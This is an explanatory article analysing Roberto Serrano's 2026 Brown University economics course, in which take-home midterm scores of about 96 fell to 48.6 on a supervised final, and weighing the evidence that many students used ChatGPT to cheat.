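# Roberto Serrano's comparison of take-home and in-person exam scores at Brown University (2026)

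## What happened in Serrano's course in spring 2026?

In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, gave one class an unsupervised take-home midterm and a supervised in-person final. The class averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm, and the students who took the final averaged 48.6. Serrano concluded that dozens of students had used ChatGPT to cheat on the midterm. In July 2026, the news site Inside Higher Ed published a chart showing both scores for each of the 59 students who took both exams, and the chart spread widely online as an illustration of AI cheating.

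Almost everything public about the course comes from Serrano himself, through reporters. The student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, first reported the midterm results in April, before the final exam, in *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*. Pascual (2026) gave the first detailed account of the whole episode in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University*, which the Spanish newspaper El País published on June 28 after a telephone interview. American outlets followed over the next three weeks. The reports agree on the main numbers and differ on a few minor ones.

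### The course and the shooting

Serrano holds a named chair at Brown, where he has taught for 34 years, and is known for applying game theory (the mathematics of strategic decisions) to markets. He has been blind since he was 17, and an assistant writes on the whiteboard for him in class.

The course was ECON 1170, Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, an advanced undergraduate course in mathematical economics that Serrano had taught for nearly two decades. Welfare economics studies when one way of dividing a society's resources is better than another. Social choice theory studies how people who want different things can make a collective decision, and whether any method of doing so is free of serious flaws. In both subjects, students learn a model, which is a set of assumptions about people and their options, and then have to prove what follows from it.

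Serrano normally gave this course's exams in person, but a mass shooting at Brown changed his mind. On December 13, 2025, a gunman opened fire in a classroom during a review session for the introductory economics course, which one of Serrano's colleagues taught. Two students died and nine were wounded. One of the dead, Ella Cook, had visited Serrano's office that week to ask him to be her adviser, and two of the wounded were his students.

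The new semester began little more than a month later. Serrano told Inside Higher Ed that quite a few students had said they felt anxious about being in a classroom, according to an excerpt in the Why Evolution Is True blog post *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), which quotes the article at length. He thought letting them take their exams at home was the appropriate response. He had never done this before in the course, and he told Pascual that he had never done it in any other course at Brown.

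### A closed-book exam at home

Serrano's take-home exam was closed-book. Many take-home exams let students consult their notes and the textbook, but Serrano allowed no notes, no help from other people and no AI. Students were supposed to work somewhere private, using only what they already knew, as in an exam hall but with practically unlimited time.

Only the students' word enforced this. They signed an academic integrity pledge when they took the test, according to Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight*, a Washington Post article. Relying on a pledge was less odd at an Ivy League university than it would be elsewhere, though it sounds naive in hindsight. Princeton had run its exams without supervision since 1893 under a student honor code, and its faculty voted to bring in proctors only in May 2026.

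The original plan for ECON 1170 was to make both the midterm and the final take-home exams. This was in the syllabus, so anyone choosing courses that semester could see that neither exam would be supervised.

The take-home format also appealed to Serrano for an academic reason. Because the exam did not have to fit into a classroom slot, he could set harder problems and see how far the class could get. He took models that the students had met in lectures, changed some of the assumptions, and asked them to show whether certain statements were true or false in the altered models.

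A famous result from the field, which is not an item from Serrano's paper, illustrates why this kind of question is hard. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual voters' rankings of the options into one ranking for the group. He assumed that there are at least three options and that voters may rank them in any order. He also required that the rule rank one option above another whenever every voter does, and that the group's ranking of any two options depend only on how voters rank those two. He proved that the only rules meeting these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking always copies the same voter's.

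The second model changes an assumption. The options lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and every voter has a favorite spot on the line and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of voters, plain majority voting now produces a consistent group ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions without making anyone a dictator. The statement "every such rule is a dictatorship", which was true in the first model, is therefore false in this one.

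A student who has only memorized the theorem will get that question wrong, but one who understands the proof can find the step that relied on the dropped assumption and then construct a counterexample. A single counterexample that satisfies the new assumptions is enough to refute a general statement, while proving one requires an argument that covers every case the assumptions allow. Students aren't told whether the statement is true, so part of the difficulty is deciding what to try to prove.

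### The midterm

Enrollment in Serrano's course jumped to 86 in spring 2026. Serrano told the local news site GoLocalProv that it had previously been at most 30, and as low as 8 in one semester, according to an interview quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Brown University Prof Alleges Widespread Cheating With Help From AI* (2026). He attributes the increase to the promise of take-home exams. That is his guess, though it is hard to think of another change that would nearly triple the course's previous maximum enrollment.

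All 86 students took the midterm on March 5. The average was 96, and the median was 98, as The Brown Daily Herald reported. Forty students scored 100, so the other 46 must have averaged about 92 or 93.

Serrano told most reporters, including those at Inside Higher Ed and GoLocalProv, that the midterm average had ranged from about 65 to 80 in previous years. The Herald's April article gave his range as 65 to 85, and nobody has published the year-by-year figures, so the upper end is slightly uncertain. With either range, the spring 2026 average was more than ten points higher than any earlier one, even though Serrano had deliberately made the exam harder and the course had about three times its previous highest enrollment.

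The graders had meanwhile warned Serrano about odd passages in some answers. When they gave ChatGPT the exam questions, its answers resembled what many students had written. Serrano decided that the scores could not stand, but chose not to cancel them immediately.

### The announcement

Serrano told the class that he suspected widespread cheating and that the final would be in person, contrary to the syllabus. The midterm would stay valid for the time being, but he would void it if the distribution of final marks was not roughly similar to the distribution of midterm marks. In that case, the final would count for more than the planned half of the course grade.

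He described this as giving the class "a chance to prove me wrong," but added that a mismatch "is of course what I expect to happen," in Inside Higher Ed's wording, which appears in beSpacific's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI to Cheat*. Inside Higher Ed reports that he wrote this to the class. The Chronicle of Higher Education, which interviewed him in early July, reports that he said it in nearly the same words, but without the remark about expecting a mismatch.

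Whether the midterm counted depended on the distribution of marks across the whole class, such as how many students scored in the 90s and how many in the 70s. A student who honestly earned a 95 in March and another 95 in May would still lose the midterm mark if enough classmates did badly on the final. A student who cheated in March and did badly in May would keep the midterm mark if the class as a whole repeated its midterm performance. The announcement, as reported, put no number on "roughly similar," which left the decision to Serrano, though the results did not require a precise threshold.

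The students responded with silence. Serrano told Fortune that he thought most of the cheaters were not in the room (Gioino, 2026, *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*). He asked those who were there why they had come to a university if they refused to learn, and reminded them of the pledge they had signed.

### Who left, and how the rest did

Students then began to leave the course. The College Fix's *Brown University professor bans take-home exams after mass cheating* (2026) quotes an interview with the Chronicle in which Serrano described a steady flow of departures between March and May. By the end, 18 of the original 86 students had dropped the class. Another 9 stayed enrolled but did not sit the final, which left 59 who took it.

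Gioino and Svrluga both write that 27 students dropped the course, but that figure combines the two groups. Pascual writes at one point that 89 students took the midterm, but the same article gives an enrollment of 86 and 27 absentees, which leaves 59.

Of the 27 students who did not take the final, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. They made up more than half of the 40 students with perfect midterm scores, whereas only 5 of the other 46 students did not take the final. On those counts, 18 students with perfect midterm scores took the final.

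The three-hour final took place in May. The average was 48.6, which some early reports round down to 48. Serrano called it by far the lowest in the history of the course, in which no earlier final had averaged below 65. The midterm average, by contrast, had been 96, which was 16 points above the top of its usual range. The midterm average includes all 86 students, while the final average includes only the 59 who remained.

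Three students scored zero on the final. Serrano told the Chronicle that "quite a few" had come in, signed the exam and handed it in blank. If blank exams received zeros, at most three students did this. The highest mark was 95, and the student who got it had scored about the same on the midterm. Serrano told Svrluga that a sizable group had done very well on the final and clearly knew the difficult material.

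Serrano voided the midterm because the condition for keeping it had not been met. He made the final worth 80 percent of the course grade and lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40, according to Aftermath's *How AI Is Ruining Education, In One Handy Chart* (2026). Even with the lower pass mark, 19 of the 59 students failed the course. He has since permanently stopped giving take-home exams, and from the next academic year weekly homework in his courses will no longer count toward the grade, because students can also do it with AI.

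## What does the chart show, and who drew it?

Serrano supplied the scores, and Emma Whitford, a reporter at Inside Higher Ed, made the chart with Datawrapper, an online charting tool. It appeared in her article of July 8, 2026. FlowingData, a website about data visualization, also credits Whitford.

Some coverage, including TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*, attributes the chart to Serrano, an understandable mistake because he compiled the data. He did so before the press took an interest in the final. In a passage quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Whitford writes that in May Serrano sent "the data shown above" to Brown's Standing Committee on the Academic Code, the elected faculty body that rules on cheating cases. El País didn't report the final exam results until June 28.

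The chart's accuracy depends on Serrano's records, since nobody has published the marked exams. There is no obvious reason to doubt his records. Brown's spokesman responded to Whitford with a statement about how professors should file complaints, and in the part she quotes he does not dispute any of the scores.

### How to read it

The chart has one line for each of the 59 students who took both exams, labeled S1 to S59 instead of by name. On each line, an orange dot marks the midterm score, a gray dot marks the final exam score, and the distance between them is the student's score gap.

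Nearly all the orange dots, which show midterm scores, are between 85 and 100, according to the caption in The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. The gray dots, which show final scores, range from 0 to 95.

Whitford appears to have sorted the students by final score, highest first. S1 had the highest final score in the class, and S57, S58 and S59 had the three zeros. Sorting by midterm score or by score gap would instead have put S22 at one end of the chart, because S22 had the lowest midterm score and was the only student to do better on the final.

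Any 59 final scores will form a slope when sorted, and because nearly every orange dot is close to 100, the lines have to get longer toward the bottom. The steady widening therefore comes from the layout, which doesn't affect the size of the gaps.

The sorting also shows roughly how the final scores were distributed. S22 scored 59, so 21 students did at least that well. Because the pass mark was 40 and the final made up most of the course grade, the 19 students who failed were probably mostly the 19 at the bottom of the chart, with final scores below about 40. That leaves around 18 students between 40 and 59.

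### Individual students

According to TechSpot's reading of the chart, S1 scored 95.5 on the midterm and 95 on the final. Svrluga gives both scores as 95, evidently after rounding.

S22 scored 55 on the midterm, the lowest of the 59 students, and 59 on the final, which ranked about 22nd and was ten points above the average. Almost all of that rise in rank came from other students' scores falling.

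S57, S58 and S59 each fell from 100 to 0, the largest possible drop. They probably handed in some of the blank exams that Serrano described. If so, their gray dots reflect a decision to give up and don't show how much economics the students knew.

Most of the others' scores fell by more than 30 points. According to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*, only S1 and S22 had a final score within 10 percent of their midterm score. S1 was therefore the only student to score 90 or more on the final, since anyone else who did would have been within 10 percent of even a perfect midterm score.

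Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave "props" to students 1, 22 and 31 in a post that Why Evolution Is True reproduces. S31's place in the order implies a final score of at most 59, and the midterm score must have been more than 10 percent higher than the final score. Presumably S31 stood out to Nyhan because the midterm score was modest for this class.

TechSpot goes further and infers that only two students probably took the exams without AI. The chart can't support that. Suppose a student scored 97 at home, with practically unlimited time, and 82 in a three-hour exam later in the course. The chart would show the same 15-point line whether or not the student had used AI at home. Serrano praised a sizable group for its work on the final, and everyone in that group except S1 must have scored below 90 and fallen by more than 10 percent. A student's score can therefore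 drop substantially even if the student has learned the subject.

### Did the midterm predict the final?

A chart with a line for each student makes it easy to see whose scores fell, but harder to see whether the students who did best on the midterm also tended to do best on the final. The usual measure of this is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the two sets of scores rise together almost in a straight line, and a value near 0 means they show no such tendency.

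The blog Why Evolution Is True said the chart appeared to show no correlation. A reader then commented that they had calculated no correlation across all the students, but a correlation of 0.38 after dropping "two lows" and everyone who scored 100.

The first result is about what one would expect from the cases above. Eighteen of the 59 students scored 100 on the midterm, and their scores on the final went as low as zero. Most of the rest were within 15 points of each other on the midterm, so the midterm barely distinguished them. S22, who had the lowest midterm score but an above-average final, also lowers the correlation.

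The 0.38 is weaker evidence because the reader chose which students to leave out after seeing the data. But it suggests that, among students with high but imperfect midterm scores, those scores still reflected ability a little.

Midterm scores didn't predict final exam scores, so the midterm was a poor measure of what students could do unaided. The correlation can't show why. Scores would also have bunched near the top if the midterm had been far too easy, though Serrano says he made it harder than usual.

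### What does "50%" mean?

Several headlines reduced the results to one number, a 50% fall in scores. Nate Anderson's headline in the technology magazine Ars Technica gave that figure, and eDiscovery Today's *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (2026) repeated it. The Israeli technology site CTech wrote that scores "plunged by 50%."

The class average fell from 96 to 48.6. That drop of 47.4 points is about 49 percent of the starting average, which the headlines rounded to 50 percent.

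The figure is easy to misread, partly because reporters also write the scores as percentages. A drop from 96 percent to 48.6 percent is 47.4 percentage points, or 49 percent. The two numbers are close only because the starting average was close to 100. If a class average fell from 60 to 30, it would drop by 30 points but by 50 percent.

The figure is a ratio of two averages, which many different sets of scores could produce, so it doesn't mean that half the students cheated. For example, the average would have fallen to 48.6 if half the class had kept a score of 96 and the other half had dropped to about 1, or if every student had dropped to 48.6.

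S1 lost about half of one percent of their marks, S22 gained 7 percent, and S57, S58 and S59 lost all of theirs, so the students did not each lose half.

Those three zeros lowered the average on the final by less than three points. All 59 students averaged 48.6, and the 56 who scored above zero averaged 51.2 (59 × 48.6 ÷ 56). That is still far below any average Serrano remembers from earlier years.

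Whitford's chart has no scores from those earlier years, so it can't show how large a fall would be normal. Yisu (2026), in *AI × LEARNING*, a newsletter on teaching at Duke Kunshan University in China, supplied the comparison with a plainer bar chart. It shows the 96 beside the usual midterm range of 65 to 80, and the 48.6 beside 65, a level no earlier final average had dropped below. If those figures are right, the class average never fell by more than 15 points between the midterm and the final in previous years. In 2026 it fell by 47.4. The two exams also differed in time and content, so these figures don't show how much of the difference was inflation.

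### The 27 students who are missing

The 27 students who took only the midterm are included in the average of 96 but not in the 48.6, and they do not appear on the chart.

The orange dots leave out 27 students, 22 of whom scored 100 on the midterm. As a result, perfect scores make up 47 percent of all midterm results but only 31 percent of the orange dots. Someone who sees only the chart will underestimate how many students got everything right at home.

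It would be reasonable to worry that this also distorts the fall in the average. To check, one needs the midterm average of the 59 alone. No outlet has reported it, but simple arithmetic gives a good estimate:

- The whole class earned about 8,256 points on the midterm (86 × 96).
- The 22 absent students with perfect scores account for 2,200 of those points, which leaves 6,056 for the 59 and the other five absent students.
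- If those five all scored just under 100, they earned nearly 500 points together, and the 59 averaged about 94.
- If the five all scored 55, as low as the lowest score on the chart, they earned 275 points, and the 59 averaged about 98.

The students on the chart therefore averaged between about 94 and 98 on the midterm. The blog reader who calculated the correlation also put the average across both exams at about 72. If that figure covers all 59 students, their midterm average was about 95, which is within that range.

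For the 59 people who took both exams, scores thus fell by between 45 and 50 points, compared with the 47.4 in the headlines. The students who left hardly affect the size of the fall, because their midterm scores were very high, as were those of nearly everyone who stayed.

Nyhan wrote that because the chart comes after the 27 students left, "the reality is even worse." He may well be right, given how many of them had perfect scores, but nobody can calculate how they would have done on the final.

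If all 27 absent students had taken the exam and scored zero, the class would have averaged 33. If they had all scored 100, the 86 students would have earned 5,567 points, an average of 64.7, which is still slightly below 65, the bottom of the range for earlier finals. So the absences can't explain the record low.

### Where the published figures disagree

The main results are the same in every account, give or take some rounding. A few of the supporting figures are not.

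| Figure | Versions in print | Best supported |
|---|---|---|
| Students who took the midterm | 86 in The Brown Daily Herald and Gioino; 89 at one point in Pascual | 86 |
| Students who left before the final | 27 "dropped" in Gioino and Svrluga; 18 dropped and 9 stayed enrolled but absent in Inside Higher Ed | 18 and 9 |
| Past midterm averages | 65 to 80 in Gioino and Inside Higher Ed; 65 to 85 in The Brown Daily Herald; 60s to 80s in Svrluga | 65 to 80, with some doubt about the top |
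| Average on the final | 48 in Pascual and Gioino; 48.6 in Inside Higher Ed and Svrluga | 48.6 |

A commenter on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, picked up Pascual's mistaken figure of 89 and concluded that "about 85 out of 89 students cheated." The commenter got the class size wrong and also made a claim about 30 people who have no line on the chart.

Of these disagreements, only the range of past midterm averages affects the argument, and it is harder to settle. More reports give 65 to 80, but both versions come from Serrano, so the number of reports is weak evidence. If the top of the range were 85 instead of 80, the take-home exam's margin over the highest past midterm average would fall from 16 points to 11.

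## Did students use AI on the midterm?

Many students did, and the best evidence is their own admission. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026), based on a November interview with Serrano, reports that 53 of the 86 students told him they had used AI tools.

The July coverage mentioned no admissions of cheating, so people argued from the scores and from what the graders had noticed. They often treated three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that many students broke the exam rules, that they did it with AI, and that at least 50 of them did it. A student who phoned a friend would have broken the rules without using AI, and suspicious papers can show that cheating was common without showing how many students cheated.

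### The admissions

Serrano told The Korea Daily that he got students to talk by removing the penalty for telling the truth. The whole midterm was void, so nobody who confessed would get a zero for it. He also required an essay on the role of a university education.

If the count is right, it largely settles all three claims. The exam rules banned AI, so anyone who used it broke them, and 53 is more than 50. It is hard to see why many students would confess falsely, since they had nothing obvious to gain. Guilty students had some reason to keep quiet, because a Brown committee could punish cheating, so 53 is more likely to be too low than too high.

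Nobody has published the admissions or the question that Serrano asked, so "using AI tools" could mean anything from having ChatGPT write every proof to checking one answer with it. It is also unclear whether Serrano heard from the students who had left. Only 27 people missed the final, so at least 26 of the 53 students who admitted using AI must be among the 59 on the chart. If Serrano asked only those 59, 90 percent of them admitted it.

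The figure of 53 confessions also comes from Serrano through the Korea Daily, which is imprecise about some other details. It puts the usual midterm average at around 65, the bottom of the range he gave elsewhere, and says Brown recommended the take-home format, which earlier reports describe as his own decision. A Mexican columnist, Hernández Vélez, also mentions 53 confessions in *La inteligencia artificial pone en riesgo el sentido común*. But the column says only two students passed the final, when 40 of the 59 passed the course, so it does little to corroborate the figure.

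It is therefore worth asking how strong the case would be without the confessions.

### The convoluted proof

The most specific evidence of AI use came from the graders. In April, Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that one midterm question had a "very simple, direct proof." ChatGPT instead produced a long argument by contradiction, and so did many students. Gioino reports that the same reasoning appeared in dozens of exams.

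An invented example, far easier than anything in ECON 1170, shows the difference between the two kinds of proof. The task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

- **Direct proof.** An even number is twice a whole number, so call the two numbers 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number, so it is even.
- **Proof by contradiction.** Suppose the statement is false. Then there are two even numbers, 2a and 2b, whose sum is odd. Every odd number is one more than an even number, so 2a + 2b = 2c + 1 for some whole number c. Rearranging gives 2(a + b − c) = 1, which makes 1 twice a whole number. That is impossible, so the statement must be true.

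Both proofs are correct. The proof by contradiction is less direct, because it assumes the opposite of the statement and then shows that this leads to a contradiction. Mathematicians often use the method, and for some statements it is the natural choice. A student who uses it where a direct proof would do may simply have missed the shorter proof.

The match is suspicious because so many students used the same roundabout argument. There are many roundabout ways to prove the result, so people working alone shouldn't often pick the same one. If 30 students all wrote the short proof, that would not be suspicious, since there are few ways to write it.

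Some made-up numbers illustrate how strong this evidence could be. Suppose each student, working alone, had a one-in-ten chance of finding ChatGPT's argument. In a class of 86, about nine students would be expected to find it. "Dozens" means at least 24, and the chance of that many finding it would be about 1 in 400,000.

That calculation assumes that the students came up with their proofs independently. If Serrano had proved something similar by contradiction in class, many of them might have copied his approach. But he presumably hadn't taught this argument, because according to the Inside Higher Ed excerpt in Why Evolution Is True, he found it "very contrived" and thought no human had written it.

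Serrano did not publish the question, ChatGPT's answer or the number of papers that resembled it, which makes the match harder to judge. The graders were already suspicious when they made the comparison, and people looking for a resemblance tend to find one. It would be a good check to count how often the same students chose needless proofs by contradiction on the final, where they had no chatbot, but no report mentions such a count.

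A perfect match would mean that the proof originally came from ChatGPT, but it wouldn't prove that each of these students used ChatGPT. One of them could have asked it and passed the answer on to friends.

### Could AI have done this exam?

It could. Serrano found ChatGPT's answers "kind of correct," though odd in style, and the proof by contradiction reached the right result.

Svrluga writes that AI can now solve difficult math problems, although when ChatGPT came out in 2022, some educators said such systems couldn't. Laurent Lessard, an engineering professor at Northeastern University who served on a task force on AI and assessment, told her that AI could complete a semester-long college course in about two hours.

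So Serrano's harder questions did little to protect the exam against AI. Changing a theorem's assumptions makes a question difficult for students who have only memorized the theorem, but a system that can work out a new proof can still answer it.

### The identical papers

Serrano also told The Brown Daily Herald that students who often studied together had handed in "absolutely identical" exams and lost points on the same questions.

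The lost points matter because correct answers tend to look alike anyway. Forty students lost no points, so any two of them would match in that respect. The useful evidence must come from the other 46, who lost only seven or eight points each on average. Friends who revise together may share a misunderstanding and make the same mistake, which would explain some of the overlap but not whole papers that are identical.

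The identical papers are strong evidence that some students broke the rules, because the exam banned help from other people as well as AI, but they are much weaker evidence that students used AI. Two friends could have worked through the exam together, copied one another, or shared a chatbot's answers. Chatbots usually word an answer differently each time, so if the papers matched word for word, the students probably passed around one set of answers, wherever it came from. Serrano hasn't said how many papers were identical.

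### Other ways to get a 96

High scores alone don't point to AI. There are several ways to raise a score at home, and only some of them are cheating.

The unlimited time must have helped. Someone in an exam hall may spend half an hour trying to prove a false statement and then have no time left to find a counterexample. At home, the same student can start again the next morning. An honest class in this course would surely have scored higher at home than in an exam hall, though nobody knows how much higher. It is much harder to believe that nearly half of an unusually large class would have honestly earned perfect scores on questions that were harder than usual.

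Students weren't allowed to use notes or textbooks, but nobody was watching. Genie Dickens, a Brown student, told The Brown Daily Herald that in economics courses generally, people sometimes cheat by writing formulas on a note or storing them in a calculator. Doing so would have helped less than usual on Serrano's midterm, because lecture notes wouldn't cover the altered models.

Classmates could have helped far more. If one strong student in a group solved every problem, the whole group could score near 100 without using ChatGPT. A commenter on Slashdot wrote that "you don't need AI to cheat on a take-home test." P.Z. Myers, a biologist who discusses Serrano's case in Pharyngula's *No! You’re saying students cheat?* (2026), has described how scores "shot up" when he had to give exams online during the pandemic, before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022.

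The chart can't be used to separate these explanations. A score of 100 appears as the same orange dot whether the student used a chatbot, a friend's help, a textbook or a weekend of honest work. The final doesn't help either, because moving the exam into a supervised room removed all of these at once. To isolate the effect of AI, Serrano would have needed something like a second group that took a supervised exam with no time limit, and a third that could also use notes or work together.

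Plagiarism Today's *AI Comes to the Ivy League* (2026) is one of the few reports to leave open whether students used AI. It accepts that most of the class cheated, but says that they used "AI, or something else." That wording is right if the scores are the only evidence. The matching proofs made AI the most likely explanation in July, and the admissions have since made it very hard to doubt.

### Why did so many students sign up?

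Enrollment was nearly three times the course's previous maximum. Dozens of students may have joined to cheat, but the increase alone doesn't prove it.

The jump in enrollment suggests that the take-home format was popular, but it is very weak evidence of why. Some students may have chosen the course planning to cheat. Others may have preferred an exam at home because they do badly under time pressure, or because there had been a shooting in a classroom a month earlier. A student could also have chosen the course because it looked easier, with no plan to cheat, and then given in to temptation during the exam.

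Serrano said in an interview quoted by Legal Insurrection that the course typically attracted very strong students. If the new format also drew in students who would normally have avoided such a difficult subject, the average should have fallen, which makes the high scores harder to explain without cheating.

### Why did 27 students leave?

The departures could also have an innocent explanation. Once Serrano changed the format of the final, students who had chosen the course for its take-home exams, or who were still afraid of sitting in a classroom at Brown, had a good reason to leave.

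Fifty-five percent of the students with perfect midterm scores left the course, compared with only 11 percent of the others. Normally we would expect the reverse, since students who are doing badly have the most reason to drop a course. If leaving were unrelated to midterm scores, the chance that 22 or more of the 27 students who left would have perfect scores would be about 1 in 90,000.

Fear of losing a high mark might explain why a student with a perfect score left, but it doesn't explain why perfect scorers were more likely to leave than the other students, nearly all of whom stayed. Serrano had told the class that he expected to void the midterm, so a student who had been almost certain of an A would instead have a grade that depended on one exam. The other students' marks were nearly as high on average, so they stood to lose almost as much.

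A better innocent explanation is that students with perfect scores felt like suspects. Serrano had just accused much of the class of cheating, and 100 was the most suspicious score. An honest student might have wanted to get away from that. But honest students who had scored 100 on an unusually hard exam could easily have cleared their names by taking the final and doing well. It would be odd if more than half of them had passed up the chance.

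The most likely explanation is that many of the 22 knew they couldn't repeat their scores under supervision. The departures are therefore good evidence of large-scale cheating, but not of AI use, since a student who had copied from a friend would have had the same reason to leave. They also aren't evidence against any individual student among the 27. Nine of those students never dropped the course but missed the final, which students also do when they are ill.

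### Where does "at least 50" come from?

Pascual wrote in June that Serrano had conclusive evidence that at least 50 students cheated on the midterm. The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’* attributes the number to "Serrano's count." No published account explains how he arrived at it.

Serrano could have counted the papers that resembled ChatGPT's answers, or he could have counted the students whose scores collapsed on the final and added some or all of those who left. Resemblance to ChatGPT is a sign of AI use, but the second count would also include students who had used notes and some who had only benefited from the extra time.

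The number's meaning also changed as it spread. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. Its entry, *AI-Driven Cheating Scandal Uncovered at Brown University* (2026), states that at least 50 students "used ChatGPT to cheat," while Pascual had written only that they cheated.

The 53 admissions closely match Serrano's estimate of "at least 50", but no report gives the date he received them. If students confessed before the end of June, the estimate may be 53 rounded down, which would leave only one piece of evidence. Later admissions would confirm a number he had reached some other way.

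Serrano probably obtained the 53 confessions after his July interviews. The Korea Daily says that he turned to confessions after Brown failed to open a formal investigation. In the July interviews he still argued from the scores and the matching proofs, which would be strange if he already had the confessions. The headline of Nature's August 10 article, *I caught my students using AI to cheat in an exam* (2026), is also much blunter than Inside Higher Ed's "suspects" a month earlier, though headlines often go further than the evidence.

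### Does anyone disagree?

Serrano told Svrluga that it was "basically impossible" to explain the data by anything other than "massive cheating." He didn't mention AI in that sentence, and the claim is better supported without it. Each piece of evidence has an innocent explanation, but the explanations don't fit together well. For example, extra time might explain the high scores, but not the identical papers or the rush of perfect scorers to leave.

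Hardly anyone has publicly disputed that students used AI on the midterm. The three undergraduates The Brown Daily Herald quoted in April talked about why students cheat, and none of them defended the midterm scores. No statistician appears to have offered another explanation for the scores. FlowingData, which covers how to read charts, wrote that "it seems most of the students used AI."

Commentators disagree about how far above 50 the number of students who cheated is. In a post reproduced by Aftermath, the writer Samantha Hancox-Li concluded from the chart that everyone had cheated "with the exception of maybe two people." Riley MacLeod, who writes for Aftermath, saw a few other plausible pairs of scores in the same chart and thought it likely that some of the class had been honest. MacLeod's reading is safer, because 33 of the 86 students are not known to have admitted anything and no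 published evidence shows which of them were honest.

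## How much did AI raise the midterm marks?

AI probably raised the class average by more than 20 points, but nobody can say exactly how much. Measuring the increase would require comparing each student's midterm mark with the mark the same student would have earned on the same exam, with the same practically unlimited time, but without forbidden help. Serrano has only the actual marks, because no student took the midterm both ways.

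Any estimate therefore needs a baseline for what students would have scored without AI. The obvious choices, the averages on past midterms and the average on the 2026 final, give very different estimates.

The estimates cover every kind of forbidden help, including a friend's help or a hidden textbook, because neither baseline can isolate the effect of AI. It is reasonable to assume that AI caused most of the inflation, since 53 students reportedly admitted using it.

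### Two baselines

Subtracting the usual midterm averages of 65 to 80 from 96 gives an inflation of 16 to 31 points.

Using the final as the baseline gives an estimated increase of 96 − 48.6 = 47.4 points. The estimate barely changes for the 59 students alone, who averaged between about 94 and 98 at home.

Reading the length of each line in the chart as the amount of cheating means using the final as the baseline. This works only if the students would have earned the same marks at home in March, without help, as they earned in a three-hour exam in May. Using past midterms as the baseline assumes instead that the 2026 class would have done about as well on this midterm as earlier classes did on theirs.

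### Splitting the gap

Some simple algebra shows how the two estimates are related. Let M be the average on a typical past midterm. Then:

96 − 48.6 = (96 − M) + (M − 48.6)

This holds for any M, because M cancels out. The term 96 − M is how far the 2026 midterm was above the usual midterm level, and M − 48.6 is how far the 2026 final was below that level.

| Past midterm average (M) | Midterm above M | Final below M | Midterm's share of the gap |
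|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 31 points | 16.4 points | 65% |
| 72.5 | 23.5 points | 23.9 points | 50% |
| 80 | 16 points | 31.4 points | 34% |

The 72.5 is only the midpoint of the range of past averages, since nobody has published the average for each year. It's still a better guess than either end of the range, because some of the highest and lowest averages may well have come from very small classes. Earlier classes had between 8 and 30 students, and the average of a small class varies more by chance. If individual marks typically differ from the average by 15 points, the average of 8 students will typically be off by about 5 points, but the average of 86 students by less than 2.

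About half the gap comes from an unusually high midterm average, and about half from an unusually low final average. Cheating on the midterm in March would not directly lower marks on the supervised final in May. If the students had cheated on the midterm but were otherwise like earlier classes, they should have averaged at least 65 on the final, as every earlier class did, and the gap would have been at most 31 points. Instead, their final average was 16.4 points below the previous low, and something other than inflated midterm marks must explain that.

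### Did the take-home exams attract weaker students?

The best-documented change is the size of the class, which was nearly three times the previous maximum. Serrano told Pascual that the course usually attracted few students, but very good ones. If the promise of take-home exams brought in dozens of people who would normally have avoided a hard course, the 2026 class may have been weaker than usual. This selection effect would mean that the class was not comparable with those of earlier years.

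A weaker class could explain much of the low average on the final. Suppose that 30 of the 59 students who took it were typical of the course and averaged 65. The other 29 would then have to average about 32 for the overall average to be 48.6. That is roughly compatible with the results, in which about 22 students scored 59 or more and 19 failed. This split would also account for the strong group that Serrano praised. But many other combinations would give the same average, and nobody has published the students' earlier grades, which would show whether the newcomers were weaker.

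The newcomers probably weren't complete beginners, since students had to take intermediate microeconomics before ECON 1170, at least in earlier years. But they could meet that requirement with a less mathematical version of the course and still be badly prepared for an exam that consisted of proofs. Past students warned that anyone taking ECON 1170 needed to be comfortable with proofs.

The newcomers were probably weaker, since a course that triples its enrollment this way is unlikely to keep the same standard of student, but this is still conjecture.

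### Lost learning

Students may also have learned less than earlier classes because AI did their work for them. This differs from inflation, which makes a mark higher than the student's knowledge deserves. A low mark on a supervised exam can accurately reflect how little a student has learned.

Two invented students, Ann and Ben, show the difference. If they did all the coursework honestly, each would know enough to score 75 on either exam.

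- Ann does the coursework herself and uses AI only on the midterm, where she scores 97. On the final she scores 75. Her score gap is 22 points, and all of it is inflation.
- Ben has AI do his homework all semester. By March he knows enough to score only 55, but he uses AI on the midterm and also gets 97. By May he has fallen further behind and scores 45. His score gap is 52 points. Of these, 42 are inflation, and the other 10 come from falling further behind between the two exams.

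Comparing Ben's midterm mark with past midterms would miss much of its inflation. If earlier classes averaged 75, his mark would appear inflated by 22 points, the same as Ann's, but it was 42 points higher than he could have earned.

Students in Serrano's course may have learned less because they used AI, though there is no direct evidence of this. In earlier years the course had ten weekly problem sets, and students said that working through them was important preparation for the exams. A student who gave them to a chatbot would have missed that practice.

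His colleagues have seen signs of it in their own courses. Sylvia Kuo, who teaches economics at Brown, told The Brown Daily Herald in April that her students' exam scores had fallen in the past year, although the exams had covered roughly the same content for more than a decade. She thought students were not using their own brains to learn the material. Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, an assistant professor, described "perfect performance" on homework but poor performance on tests, and made homework count for less in his grades.

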